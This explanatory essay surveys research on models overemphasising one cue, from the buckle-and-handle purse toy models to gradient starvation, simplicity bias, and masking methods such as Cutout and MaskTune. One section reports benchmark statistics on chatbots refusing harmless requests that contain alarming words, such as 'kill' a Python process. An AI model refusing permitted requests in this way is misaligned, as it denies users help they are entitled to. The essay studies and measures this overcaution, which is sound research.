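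One study trained two BERT classifiers on public collections of tweets and tested them alongside two commercial products. Google's Perspective recognised 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The BERT classifiers got 36.0% and 48.5% of the harmless texts right. All three flagged most of the reclaimed slurs and most of the quotations that condemned hate. The other commercial product, SiftNinja, made the opposite mistake, getting 86.6% of the harmless texts right but catching only 9.0% of the hateful ones.

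Perspective's results don't fit the 2021 definition of an overemphasised feature, which requires a model to fail when the cue is absent. Only one of the 18 hateful tests is about slurs, so its score of 89.5% on those tests means it recognised most of the hate without them. Perspective was too ready to treat a slur as enough for the label, but it didn't depend on finding one. An engineer who checked only for missed hate speech would have found little wrong with its use of slurs.

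More recent systems differ in how much weight they give the same cue. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including general-purpose language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Some sentences used a slur in a neutral or positive statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a language model from 2024) and a moderation tool from the company Mistral treated slurs as harmful almost regardless of context, while other systems gave context more weight.

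As with the masks, different results on the same inputs show that the mistake was avoidable. It may not be a mistake if the company has chosen a different label. For example, if a company wants to remove every slur from a children's game, the presence of a slur is sufficient for that label.

The training data would help to separate two further explanations. The developers may have had too few harmless examples with slurs for the model to learn to distinguish them from hateful ones. Or they may have had plenty, but annotators labelled them hateful and the model reproduced those labels. More examples would help in the first case, but in the second only if someone also corrected the labels. Researchers can check the public tweets used to train the BERT classifiers, but not the private data behind a commercial product.

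### Harmless requests with alarming words

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and some chatbots also refuse harmless ones that sound similar. The word "kill" is a relevant cue for refusal because it appears in some harmful requests. But in "How do I kill a Python process?", the rest of the question makes it clear that "kill" means stopping a computer program.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early test for this problem. It contains 250 safe requests of ten types, including words with two meanings and questions about historical events, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 refused far fewer. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts too strongly to particular words.

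Later tests are much larger. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate 80,000 requests that sound harmful but aren't. Among the models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 categories of risk and reports that unnecessary refusals persisted across 29 models.

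The pattern in *OR-Bench* suggests that some unnecessary refusals may come from a low threshold for refusing rather than excessive reliance on words. Suppose a chatbot adds up points for signs of danger and refuses at three or more. It might refuse the Python question because it gives "kill" too many points, or because its developers lowered the threshold to two. With the lower threshold, it refuses more borderline requests of every kind, including those without an alarming word. Developers may choose this deliberately if they consider a harmful answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal.

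An evaluator can test for the word's effect by changing "kill" to "stop" in many such questions and counting how often the chatbot's answer changes. A suitable comparison is another chatbot that refuses harmful requests equally well.

Zhang and colleagues reduced unnecessary refusals by training models on harmless requests of this kind, with answers that reason about the context. They report that this didn't make the models less safe overall. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to keep its answers safe, whereas earlier training had focused on whether to accept or refuse the request. The paper reports gains in both safety and helpfulness.

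A lower refusal rate is not enough to show that a model weighs words better. If training on harmless examples reduces refusals, the model has probably learned to use more of the sentence. But OpenAI's method could reduce refusals even if the model remained just as sensitive to "kill", because a suspicious word would no longer have to lead to a refusal.

Private training data also make the scores harder to interpret. *XSTest* has been public since 2023, so a newer model may have been trained on its questions or close copies of them. Such a model could answer the Python question correctly and still refuse a similar question in unfamiliar wording. Newly written questions reduce this risk, but only the training data can show why a model refused. In training, alarming words may have appeared almost entirely in requests the model was supposed to refuse, or the examples may have been balanced and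 the model neglected the context anyway.

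## Why training settles on one relevant cue

A model can neglect good cues even when its training data contain plenty of them. Training changes a model mainly in response to examples it still gets wrong or is unsure about. Once one cue is enough for most examples, training does little to teach the model the others. This effect appears even in a model with only two weights.

### Two cues that always agree

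Suppose a purse classifier receives two numbers for each picture, a buckle reading and a handle reading. The label y is +1 for purses and −1 for other objects. The buckle reading is always a·y and the handle reading is always b·y, so either cue alone is enough to label every picture correctly. The strengths a and b determine only the size of the readings.

The classifier multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results and answers "purse" if the sum is positive. The margin m is this sum multiplied by the label. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the classifier becomes more confident:

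m = a·w₁ + b·w₂

Engineers usually train such a classifier to minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), a form of cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, changing each weight in proportion to how much the change helps. With very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

rate of change of w₁ = a ÷ (1 + e^m)

rate of change of w₂ = b ÷ (1 + e^m)

Both rates contain the factor 1 ÷ (1 + e^m), which falls from 1/2 at the start, when the margin m is zero, to 1/100 when the classifier is 99% confident. So as the buckle raises the margin, it also slows the learning of the handle. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio a to b. Each cue's contribution to the margin is its strength times its weight, so the contributions are in the ratio a² to b².

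With strengths of 1 for the buckle and 0.1 for the handle, the handle supplies about 1% of the margin. If someone hides the buckle, so that its reading is zero, the classifier's confidence in "purse" falls from 99% to 51%. If the purse has no buckle, the reading is −1, as it is for other objects, and the classifier is 99% confident that it isn't a purse.

A classifier given only the handle reading would also become 99% confident, though it would take 100 times as long as one given only the buckle reading. When both readings are present, longer training doesn't help because the handle's share of the margin stays at 1%. For the handle's contribution alone to give 99% confidence, the total margin would have to reach about 464. That would take more than 10^201 units of training time, compared with about 100 units for the classifier to become 99% confident using both readings.

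Here 1% is too little, because the readings contain no errors and the handle is therefore as good a cue as the buckle. If both readings had independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the small handle reading would be much poorer evidence, and a² to b² would be exactly the right balance. Training weights a cue by its size, which only sometimes reflects how good the cue is.

### Gradient starvation

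A model can also learn a cue more slowly because the cue is rare. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a network trained on data where every example of a class has one cue and a share λ also has a second. Neither cue appears in the other class, so either one is perfect evidence of the class.

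Imagine that every purse in the training set has a buckle and one in ten also has a chain strap. All the purses strengthen the network's response to buckles, but only a tenth of them strengthen its response to straps, and the buckle already makes those purses easy to recognise. Suppose training stops when the network's confidence in purses with only a buckle reaches c. Under the theorem's assumptions, its confidence in a purse with only a strap is then at most:

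1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − c) ÷ c)^λ)

If the target is 99% and one purse in ten has a strap, the limit is 61%. Training to 99.99% raises the limit only to 72%. If half the purses have straps, the limit at the 99% target is 91%.

To test this on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, then trained a standard deep network on them. The network classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The whiskers, ears and outlines were still in the training pictures, but the network had learned too little from them to do better than guessing. Brightness is a spurious cue here, but the same mathematics applies to cues that are part of the object, so the same process can also make a network rely too much on one relevant cue.

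*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane, one for each class. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the crescents are slightly further apart, so that a straight line fits through the narrow gap between them, the network uses only the horizontal position, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting didn't restore the curve.

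They formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when the features differ in strength and the training examples link them slightly. Likewise, in the purse classifier, raising the buckle's strength from 1 to 2 cuts the handle's share of the margin from about 1% to 0.25%.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be useful because it also keeps a network from learning accidental patterns in individual examples. They illustrate the harmful side with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every example right, so learning chess would not improve its training results. They object to the network's failure to learn chess, and see no harm in it learning the arrows as well. The same criticism applies to a purse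 classifier that uses only buckles.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of the large weights that the usual penalty targets. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and the best possible was 75%. Both networks scored 9.4% when shown colour without a digit, so both had learned to use colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident about colour and had also learned the digits' shapes.

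An overemphasised cue needs this kind of repair, because the model keeps the cue and learns others. However, the researchers used the test setting to tune the method, which engineers usually can't do. The method also needs training examples in which the cues differ. In the two-number purse classifier, the buckle and the handle always agree, so a penalty on the output changes both weights in the same proportion and leaves the handle's share at 1%.

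### Equally strong cues

The linear classifier would give equally strong cues equal shares of the margin. But Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that a nonlinear network may learn only one of them. Their theory concerns "multi-view" data, in which each of several cues is enough to identify an object. A car, for example, is recognisable by its wheels, headlights or windows. Most photographs show all three, but one taken from the front may show no wheels.

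In a simplified example, each of two classes has two cues. Both cues appear in 80% of the pictures, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. Training goes through two stages.

The network first learns one cue for each class because its random starting weights match that cue slightly better than the other. The activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output, magnifies this difference. For small inputs, the match grows at a rate proportional to a power of its current size (the third power in the main version of the theory), so a small lead quickly becomes a large one.

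The learned cue is enough for 90% of the training pictures: the 80% that show both cues and half of the rest. These pictures soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing cue, so it memorises those pictures by accidental details, such as noise. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 90% on new ones.

A model can reach high training accuracy without learning every relevant cue. A purse classifier might label every plain purse in its training set correctly because it has memorised those pictures, then fail on new pictures of plain purses.

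### Ensembles and distillation

Another network with different starting weights may learn the other cue. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, so it can use every cue that any of them has learned. If each network has an even chance of learning either of two cues, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 1 in 512.

Knowledge distillation transfers what the ensemble has learned to a single network. Engineers train the new network to match both the correct labels and the ensemble's scores for every class. Allen-Zhu and Li use the example of a car whose headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. The correct label is "car", but an ensemble that has learned cats' eyes also gives "cat" a small score. To reproduce that score, the new network has to learn cats' eyes too, even if it can already recognise every cat in the training set by its ears.

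In self-distillation, a network learns from the scores of just one other network of the same design. It can combine the cues it learns itself with those the other network has learned.

The table compares the theory with tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. In the theory column, μ is the share of pictures in which one of the two cues is largely missing. The ensemble contained ten ResNet-34 networks.

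| Method | Test error in theory | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 71.66% |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ | 76.85% |
| Network distilled from the ensemble | at most 0.001μ | 73.74% |
| Self-distillation | at most 0.26μ | 73.14% |
| Ten networks trained together as one | no theorem | 68.88% |

The last row suggests that the ensemble's advantage comes from training its networks separately, not from its size. When ten networks are trained together on their summed output, a cue learned by one raises the margin for all of them, so the others get less training signal for learning other cues.

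The measured gains are much smaller than the theoretical ones. Averaging the ten networks removed only 18% of the single network's errors, and distillation kept only 40% of that improvement. Most of the errors must have causes other than missed cues, unless all ten networks missed the same ones. The ensemble helped even though the networks had already trained with Cutout, which covers a random square in each picture.

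Allen-Zhu and Li offer two kinds of evidence that real networks contain several sufficient cues. Heatmaps for ten ResNet-34 networks highlighted different parts of the same cars, though heatmaps are weak evidence of reliance. More directly, they trained networks on only some of the channels from a middle layer of another network. With an eighth of the channels, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8% for one design, while an ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. The information is clearly redundant, although a channel needn't correspond to a part such as a wheel or headlight.

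### Simple cues before complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) argues that networks learn the simplest useful cue and can ignore all the others. If so, networks trained on the same purses should share the same weak point, whereas they would often have different ones if chance alone decided which cue each network learned. In the paper's example of telling white swans from bears, colour is a simple cue that fails only for polar bears, while shape is more complex but almost always works.

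One measure of a cue's complexity is the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. The simplest cue needs one straight cut, with one class on each side. In a "5-slab" cue, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which cues the network relied on, they scrambled some of them across the test examples, the method Fisher and colleagues use to measure model reliance. Scrambling the simple cue reduced the network to guessing, while scrambling all 249 complex cues at once had no effect. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

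Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

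A network may rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues are more reliable. In another test, the simple cue could predict the label for only 95% of examples, while each complex cue could predict it for all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple cue, and even on ordinary test data they got only about 95% of examples right. Most of the networks got more than 99% of the training examples right, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions, much as in the multi-view theory.

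Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. One input is a simple cue, another is a cue with three bands, and the rest are noise. After a short period of training, the weights on the simple cue are larger than those on the banded cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the weights on the banded cue have barely moved from their starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such studies used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They propose a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

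In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, ensembles still ignored every complex cue. If one cue is always much easier to learn, every network learns it, and averaging the networks doesn't add any other cues. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose cues are similar enough that random starting weights determine which one each network learns.

An engineer can check which situation applies by training several purse classifiers that differ only in their starting weights. If they miss different purses, an ensemble or distillation should help. If they all miss the purses without buckles, the training data or the training method has to change. Moayeri and colleagues found that their models tended to do badly on the same classes, which fits the second outcome better, but this result covers only spurious cues.

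### A few examples can change the cue

The easiest cue to learn can depend on a small part of the training data. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove this in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, a study of machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. Success is measured against a model retrained from scratch without those examples.

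In their construction, one cue, which they call a shortcut, is a single number that always agrees with the label. The other cue is whether two further numbers have the same sign. This second cue predicts the label perfectly in most of the data but predicts the wrong label in a small group, and the researchers chose the sizes of the numbers so that the two effects cancel exactly. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. When the researchers delete the small group and retrain, the network relies increasingly on the second cue, and the shortcut's relative strength falls towards zero.

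The deleted group can be an arbitrarily small share of the data, but its examples must have unusually large values for the second cue. If the group is 1% of the data, those values are about ten times as large as in the other examples. Gradient descent responds to the square of the value, so each deleted example affects training as much as 99 others.

The result also shows that networks do not always rely on the simplest cue. The shortcut still predicts the retained data perfectly and needs only one straight cut, but the retrained network eventually relies more on the more complex cue. This network contains squared terms that suit the complex cue, and with enough training they contribute more than the shortcut does. Which cue is "simple" in practice therefore depends partly on the network's design.

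Further training of the old network may not have the same effect as retraining from scratch. Dolgova and colleagues analyse a common method that gives the deleted examples random labels while continuing to train on the rest. When 1% of the examples are deleted, the shortcut still ends up about 50 times as strong as the other cue. An engineer who removes misleading examples may therefore have to retrain the model from scratch so that it learns the cue those examples had hidden.

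They also compared real image networks before and after retraining on CIFAR-100 without 20 of its 100 classes. Roughly as many features appeared as disappeared. But the retraining left out a fifth of the data, so the result doesn't show that deleting a few ordinary photographs would make a purse classifier learn handles.

### Competing cues in language models

A pretrained language model already represents many properties of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task, then mostly has to determine which of these properties the answer depends on. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose. They labelled the two groups only X and Y, so either the language or the presence of code could explain the labels. When given Spanish prose and English passages containing code, the model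 assigned labels by language.

The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties and gave each property a strength score, like a chess player's rating. The difference between two scores correctly predicted which property the model would follow in 92.4% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Language was among the strongest properties, while lying and harmful advice were among the weakest. The rankings were similar in four other language models.

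When two properties were almost equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model used. This fits both theories, with strength determining which property the model uses unless the two are nearly equal, when chance does. But in about 40% of training runs on these nearly equal pairs, the model used neither property and gave nearly every passage the same label, which neither theory predicts.

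The researchers also trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations without changing the model. Probes generally relied on whichever property changed the average activations more, as the ratio of a² to b² would suggest. Fine-tuning followed this rule much less closely. The two-weight derivation may therefore describe a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model quite well, but it is less accurate when training changes the whole model.

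This evidence is limited because the test passages set the two properties against each other, which measures the model's preference between them rather than its reliance on either. The researcher who wrote up the experiment also put the chance that its overall account is correct at around 80%.

### What the proofs assume

Each theorem depends on a small network and carefully arranged data:

| Source | Network | Data | What favours a cue |
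|---|---|---|---|
| Tachet des Combes and colleagues | One hidden layer; each class starts with its own active neurons | Two classes that a straight boundary can separate | Being common |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide network, treated as linear in its weights | Two classes and two slightly linked features | Being strong |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Two-layer convolutional network | Many classes, each with two separate cues; few examples that lack one | Random starting weights |
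| Shah and colleagues | One hidden layer with fixed output weights | One simple cue, one banded cue and noise | Being simple |
| Dolgova and colleagues | One linear term and two squared terms | Two groups whose effects on one cue cancel exactly | Which examples remain |

In all of these proofs, the researchers specify the cues in advance, whereas a network trained on photographs of purses has to learn to detect the buckle and the handle from the pixels. The "features" in the theorem by Pezeshki and colleagues are mathematical directions calculated from the whole training set, so one of them may combine a buckle with several other things.

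The networks also start with small random weights or simple fixed ones, whereas a pretrained model may already detect handles well. Training on purses then only has to give the handle enough weight. Pretraining could therefore make neglect less likely, or it could make one cue so prominent that the others contribute little. The theorems don't show which effect is larger.

Several of the arguments also depend on the model becoming confident about most of its training examples, because it then stops learning new cues from them. A large model that sees most examples only once may never become that confident on much of its data. Fine-tuning on a small labelled set is closer to the conditions in the proofs, since the model can easily fit every example.

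## What masking training data does

A purse classifier learns little about handles because it can classify most of its training pictures correctly from the buckle alone. If an engineer hides the buckle in some of those pictures, the classifier can reduce its errors on them only by using other features. Researchers have tried this with spam filters and with classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. Some delete parts of the input at random, and others delete the parts the model relies on most.

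### Deleting the most useful cue

In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis warned against giving any single feature too much weight, "however informative it may seem at training time". The word "hurricane" might be a good sign of spam in one batch of email and never appear in the next. *FeatureBoost* (2000) had described the same danger in a network that steers a car. The network learns to follow the edges of the road but not the painted stripes, which would be useful when a tunnel or a passing truck hides the edges.

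Globerson and Roweis train a linear classifier against an imaginary opponent who deletes K cues from each example. The loss for one example is:

worst-case loss = max over α of [ 1 − y w·(x ∘ (1 − α)) ]₊

Here x lists the values of the cues, w lists their weights, and y is +1 or −1 depending on the label. The list α has a 1 for each of the K deleted cues and a 0 for every other cue. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a deleted cue becomes zero. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, which means that an example costs nothing once its margin reaches 1. Training then minimises:

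½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the worst-case losses)

The first term penalises large weights, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The opponent does the most damage by deleting the K cues that contribute most to the right answer. This makes the problem a quadratic program, a standard type that computers can solve efficiently.

The toy purse classifier labels an object a purse at three points, so we can define its margin as the score minus three. With four points for the buckle and one each for the handle and the flap, a purse with all three cues has a margin of 3 and a loss of zero. Deleting the buckle leaves a margin of −1 and a loss of 2. With two points for each cue, any single deletion leaves a margin of 1, so the worst-case loss is zero. The ordinary loss on this purse is zero for both sets of weights, but the worst-case loss is lower for the even set. The penalty on squared weights is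 also lower for the even set (12 against 18), but Globerson and Roweis consider such penalties too generic because they aren't tailored to the task.

They first tested the method on artificial data in which one of 20 cues mattered much more than the rest. The more often they deleted that cue from the test examples, the more mistakes an ordinary classifier made, while the error rate of the worst-case classifier stayed roughly constant. They also trained classifiers to separate similar digits, such as 4 and 9, using 50 examples of each. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images, the worst-case classifier lost less accuracy than the ordinary one.

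On one collection of spam email, the worst-case classifier did better even when no words were missing. But both classifiers were trained on only 50 emails, and with so few examples almost any method that spreads weight across more words may help.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic, removing so much evidence that the classifier can learn little from the example. When the opponent removed 50 pixels from a handwritten nine, the remaining strokes looked very much like a seven, yet the classifier still had to answer "nine".

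### Deleting cues at random

Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, replaced the maximum with an average:

average-case loss = E[ L(x̃, y; w) ]

L is the ordinary loss, and x̃ is a copy of the example in which each cue is deleted with fixed probability q. E is the average over all possible copies. For several common losses, a formula gives this average or a close substitute without creating the copies.

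In the toy example, deleting one cue at random gives the uneven weights an average loss of 0.67, while the even weights still have no loss. Random deletion therefore favours the same weights as the worst case, but less strongly. Van der Maaten and colleagues describe this as a kind of insurance, in which training keeps some weight on every cue in case that cue is the one that survives.

One study compared training on random deletions with worst-case training on all ten handwritten digits, using 60,000 training images. With half the pixels in the test images deleted, training on random deletions cut the error rate by 40% to 60%, depending on the type of loss. The best version of this method also made fewer errors than worst-case training at every level of deletion.

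That version used a different loss from the worst-case method, which could have explained the difference in results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, used the same loss for both methods, and random deletion still did better once more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

Neither comparison shows that random deletion is the better remedy for an overemphasised feature. Both also deleted pixels at random from the test images, so training with random deletion matched the test. They also tuned each method on images with the same share of pixels missing as the test images, which an engineer could rarely do. Neither later comparison included a test like the artificial one in which Globerson and Roweis deleted one important cue, which is closer to the case of a purse that lacks only its buckle.

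Random deletion during training often reduced errors on complete inputs. Van der Maaten and colleagues reduced errors on Amazon reviews by up to 22%. Deleting 80% to 90% of the words gave the best results, but errors rose sharply when more were deleted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one classifier's error rate fell from 32.5% to 29.4%. These were linear classifiers, which had much room to improve.

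### Inputs that disappear together

Deleting pixels independently hardly ever hides a buckle. If a buckle covers 100 pixels and each has a 50% chance of being deleted, only about one copy in 10^30 will lose all of them. In nearly all the other copies, enough of the buckle remains for a network to recognise it.

The same problem affects systems that combine several sensors. Suppose a robot detects people with a camera and a microphone. When the camera fails, all its readings disappear at once, so training has to delete them together, with one random draw for the whole camera. Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest setting each input's deletion rate according to how reliable its sensor is. Their basic method deletes each input separately, so an engineer would have to change it to delete all of a sensor's inputs together at that rate.

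Suppose an engineer shows the two-number purse classifier each picture twice, once complete and once with the buckle reading set to zero, and averages the loss over the two copies. The handle reading is a tenth the size of the buckle reading, but only the handle can reduce the loss on the masked copy. The handle's contribution becomes large enough for 99% confidence after about 20,500 units of training time, compared with more than 10^201 units without the masked copies. The classifier still uses the buckle, which supplies more than half of the margin on complete pictures.

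This calculation assumes a classifier with two weights and perfect readings. In a real system, dropping a channel too often could leave the model with too few examples to learn how to combine its sensors, so its accuracy with every sensor working needs a separate check.

### Cutout and CutMix

For photographs, engineers usually hide whole regions. Cutout blanks a random rectangle in each training picture. CutMix fills the gap with the same region of another picture and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a quarter of the result comes from a picture of a belt and the rest from a picture of a purse, the label is one quarter "belt" and three quarters "purse".

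*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) analyses which cues a small network learns from artificial pictures with each method. In each picture, one patch contains a cue for the correct label, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Noise here means details unrelated to the label, such as the pattern on a tablecloth.

The cues differ in how common they are. Most purses might show a buckle, some a chain strap and a few a drawstring. A network can fit each training picture either by learning its cue or by memorising its noise, and it does whichever is faster. Under the theorems' assumptions, the order from fastest to slowest is:

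common cues, strong noise, rare cues, weak noise, extremely rare cues

Ordinary training therefore learns the buckle but memorises the tablecloths in pictures with straps or drawstrings. Once the network fits those pictures, their gradients become too small for it to learn the strap or the drawstring. Cutout sometimes blanks the patch with the strong noise. The strap then competes only with weak noise, so the network learns it. The network still doesn't learn the drawstring, because weak noise fills most of the patches and Cutout can't remove it all.

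When CutMix's loss is as low as possible, every patch in the training images of one class contributes equally to the output. The network learns even extremely rare cues, but it also memorises noise, which Oh and Yun acknowledge could reduce accuracy in practice.

The last column of the table applies their accuracy formulas to a case where 80% of pictures have a common cue, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one.

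| Training | Common cue | Rare cue | Extremely rare cue | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Learned | Guesses | Guesses | 90% |
| Cutout | Learned | Learned | Guesses | 97.5% |
| CutMix | Learned | Learned | Learned | Almost 100% |

A simulation with these frequencies and 300 training examples produced the same pattern, although its settings didn't meet all the theorems' assumptions.

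On CIFAR-10, the differences were smaller. A standard network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 96.1% with Cutout and 96.3% with CutMix, so neither method reduced accuracy on complete pictures. Oh and Yun also trained on a tenth of the data and scored the misclassified pictures with a published measure that is lower for pictures that are harder to classify. The average score was 0.687 with ordinary training, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. This suggests that the pictures still misclassified with the two methods were mainly harder ones, but the differences are slight, and the score doesn't show which cues a picture contains.

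The theorems also leave out the competition between cues that is central to the purse problem. Each artificial picture contains only one cue, so a buckle never competes with a handle. The results are about purses that show only a rare cue, much like the pictures with a missing cue in the multi-view theory. Oh and Yun don't prove that the argument for Cutout extends to competing cues, but it plausibly could, with the buckle in place of the strong noise, since blanking the buckle would also leave the handle with less competition.

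CutMix might discourage overemphasis more directly. If a patch pasted from a purse photo contains the buckle and covers a tenth of the picture, the label is only one tenth "purse", so a network that predicts "purse" whenever it detects a buckle has a high loss. However, the label depends only on area, so a patch of the same size showing only empty table from that photo also makes the label one tenth "purse".

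### MaskTune: hiding what the model uses

Random masks are wasteful if a model depends on one small region. *MaskTune*, one of the methods in Steinmann and colleagues' catalogue of shortcut remedies, finds that region and hides it. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, describe these steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, make a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to the network's answer.
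3. Cover every part of the picture whose importance is more than two standard deviations above that picture's average.
4. Train the same network on the covered pictures for a single pass, with small adjustments.
5. If wrong answers are costly, keep the original network too, and answer only when the two agree.

The fourth step has to be brief because larger adjustments or more passes made the network forget the cues it had learned first. A linear classifier wouldn't forget them, because a covered buckle has a reading of zero, which leaves its weight unchanged. A deep network uses the same internal weights for many cues, so learning the handle can damage its response to the buckle.

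Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compared this with random masking. They sorted handwritten digits into a low group (0 to 4) and a high group (5 to 9), and put a small blue square in the corner of 99% of the low training digits and 1% of the high ones. In the test, only high digits had the square. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy and random masking 59.1%. Random masks probably missed the corner most of the time. Targeted masking could have a similar advantage with a buckle, which is also small, although a buckle doesn't always appear in the same place.

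With two coloured squares, one round of masking wasn't enough. Accuracy was 18.6% with ordinary training and still below 30% after one round, but it rose to 97.0% when a second round added new masks to the old ones. If the buckle is masked, a network may come to rely on the handle alone and need another round. But each round hides more of the object, and when the masked cues are relevant, there is eventually no evidence left to learn from.

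The next table gives accuracy on photographs. The "worst group" is the combination of label and spurious cue on which the model is least accurate. In a test of hair colour, for example, it might be blond men if nearly all the men in the training data have dark hair.

| Test | Ordinary training | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, average | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Hair colour, worst group | 47.2% | 78.0% |
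| Waterbirds and landbirds, average | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds, worst group | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Nine broad ImageNet categories, original pictures | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| The same, with the background removed | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| All of ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.2% |

MaskTune lost between 0.6 and 4.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gained more than that on the difficult ones. This is often worthwhile when the masked cue is spurious, but if the cue is relevant, part of the loss could come from the network making too little use of good evidence.

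The optional fifth step replaces some mistakes with refusals to answer. If the original network depends on the buckle and the new one also uses the handle, they will often disagree about a purse without a buckle, and the system can pass the picture to a person. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the two networks' probabilities, and the system answers only if the result reaches a set minimum. On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell from 9.0% when the system answered every time to 4.7% when it answered about 90% of the time, and to 2.1% at about 79%.

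### When the hidden region is relevant

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, in *Decompose-and-Compose*, object to MaskTune's assumption that the most influential region is misleading. They found that heatmaps placed the most importance on the spurious cue, a handwritten digit, in pictures that paired the digit with a photograph. But in pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, the heatmaps placed the most importance on the bird, so MaskTune would mostly hide relevant evidence.

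The objection correctly describes how researchers use the method, which they usually present as a cure for spurious cues. But that doesn't mean hiding a relevant region does harm, and the results don't fit that prediction. In tests by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, MaskTune lowered accuracy for the worst group from 72.8% to 65.8% on the digit-and-photograph pictures, where the assumption was correct. Accuracy for the worst group rose on the birds, even though the assumption was mostly wrong there.

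MaskTune's gain on birds is probably closer to six points than to the almost 16 reported by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, who list 70.8% for ordinary training and 86.4% for MaskTune. The 86.4% is identical to the result that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues obtained after correcting mislabelled birds and removing confusing pictures. Ordinary training scored 80.8% on that corrected data.

Hiding the most influential part of a bird may have led the network to use the rest of the bird, which would correct overreliance on that part. The test can't confirm this, because its groups differ in their backgrounds and not in which parts of the bird are visible.

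Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also considered what happens when MaskTune covers a relevant region. They give the example of a network that recognises cows by the head. If the head is covered, the network has to learn something else, such as the texture of the skin, and they expect it to end up using both. As evidence that this does no harm, they report that accuracy across all of ImageNet fell by only 0.6 points. Accuracy on some classes rose, from 25% to 80% for "projectile, missile" and from 48% to 64% for "coffeepot".

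Since the average fell, accuracy on other classes must have got worse. ImageNet also has a separate class called "missile", so the network may have moved some answers from one label to the other. Hiding influential regions reduced accuracy only slightly across a large dataset, but this doesn't show that the network learned more parts of each object, because accuracy on intact pictures doesn't measure whether the network can still recognise a cow when its head is out of view.

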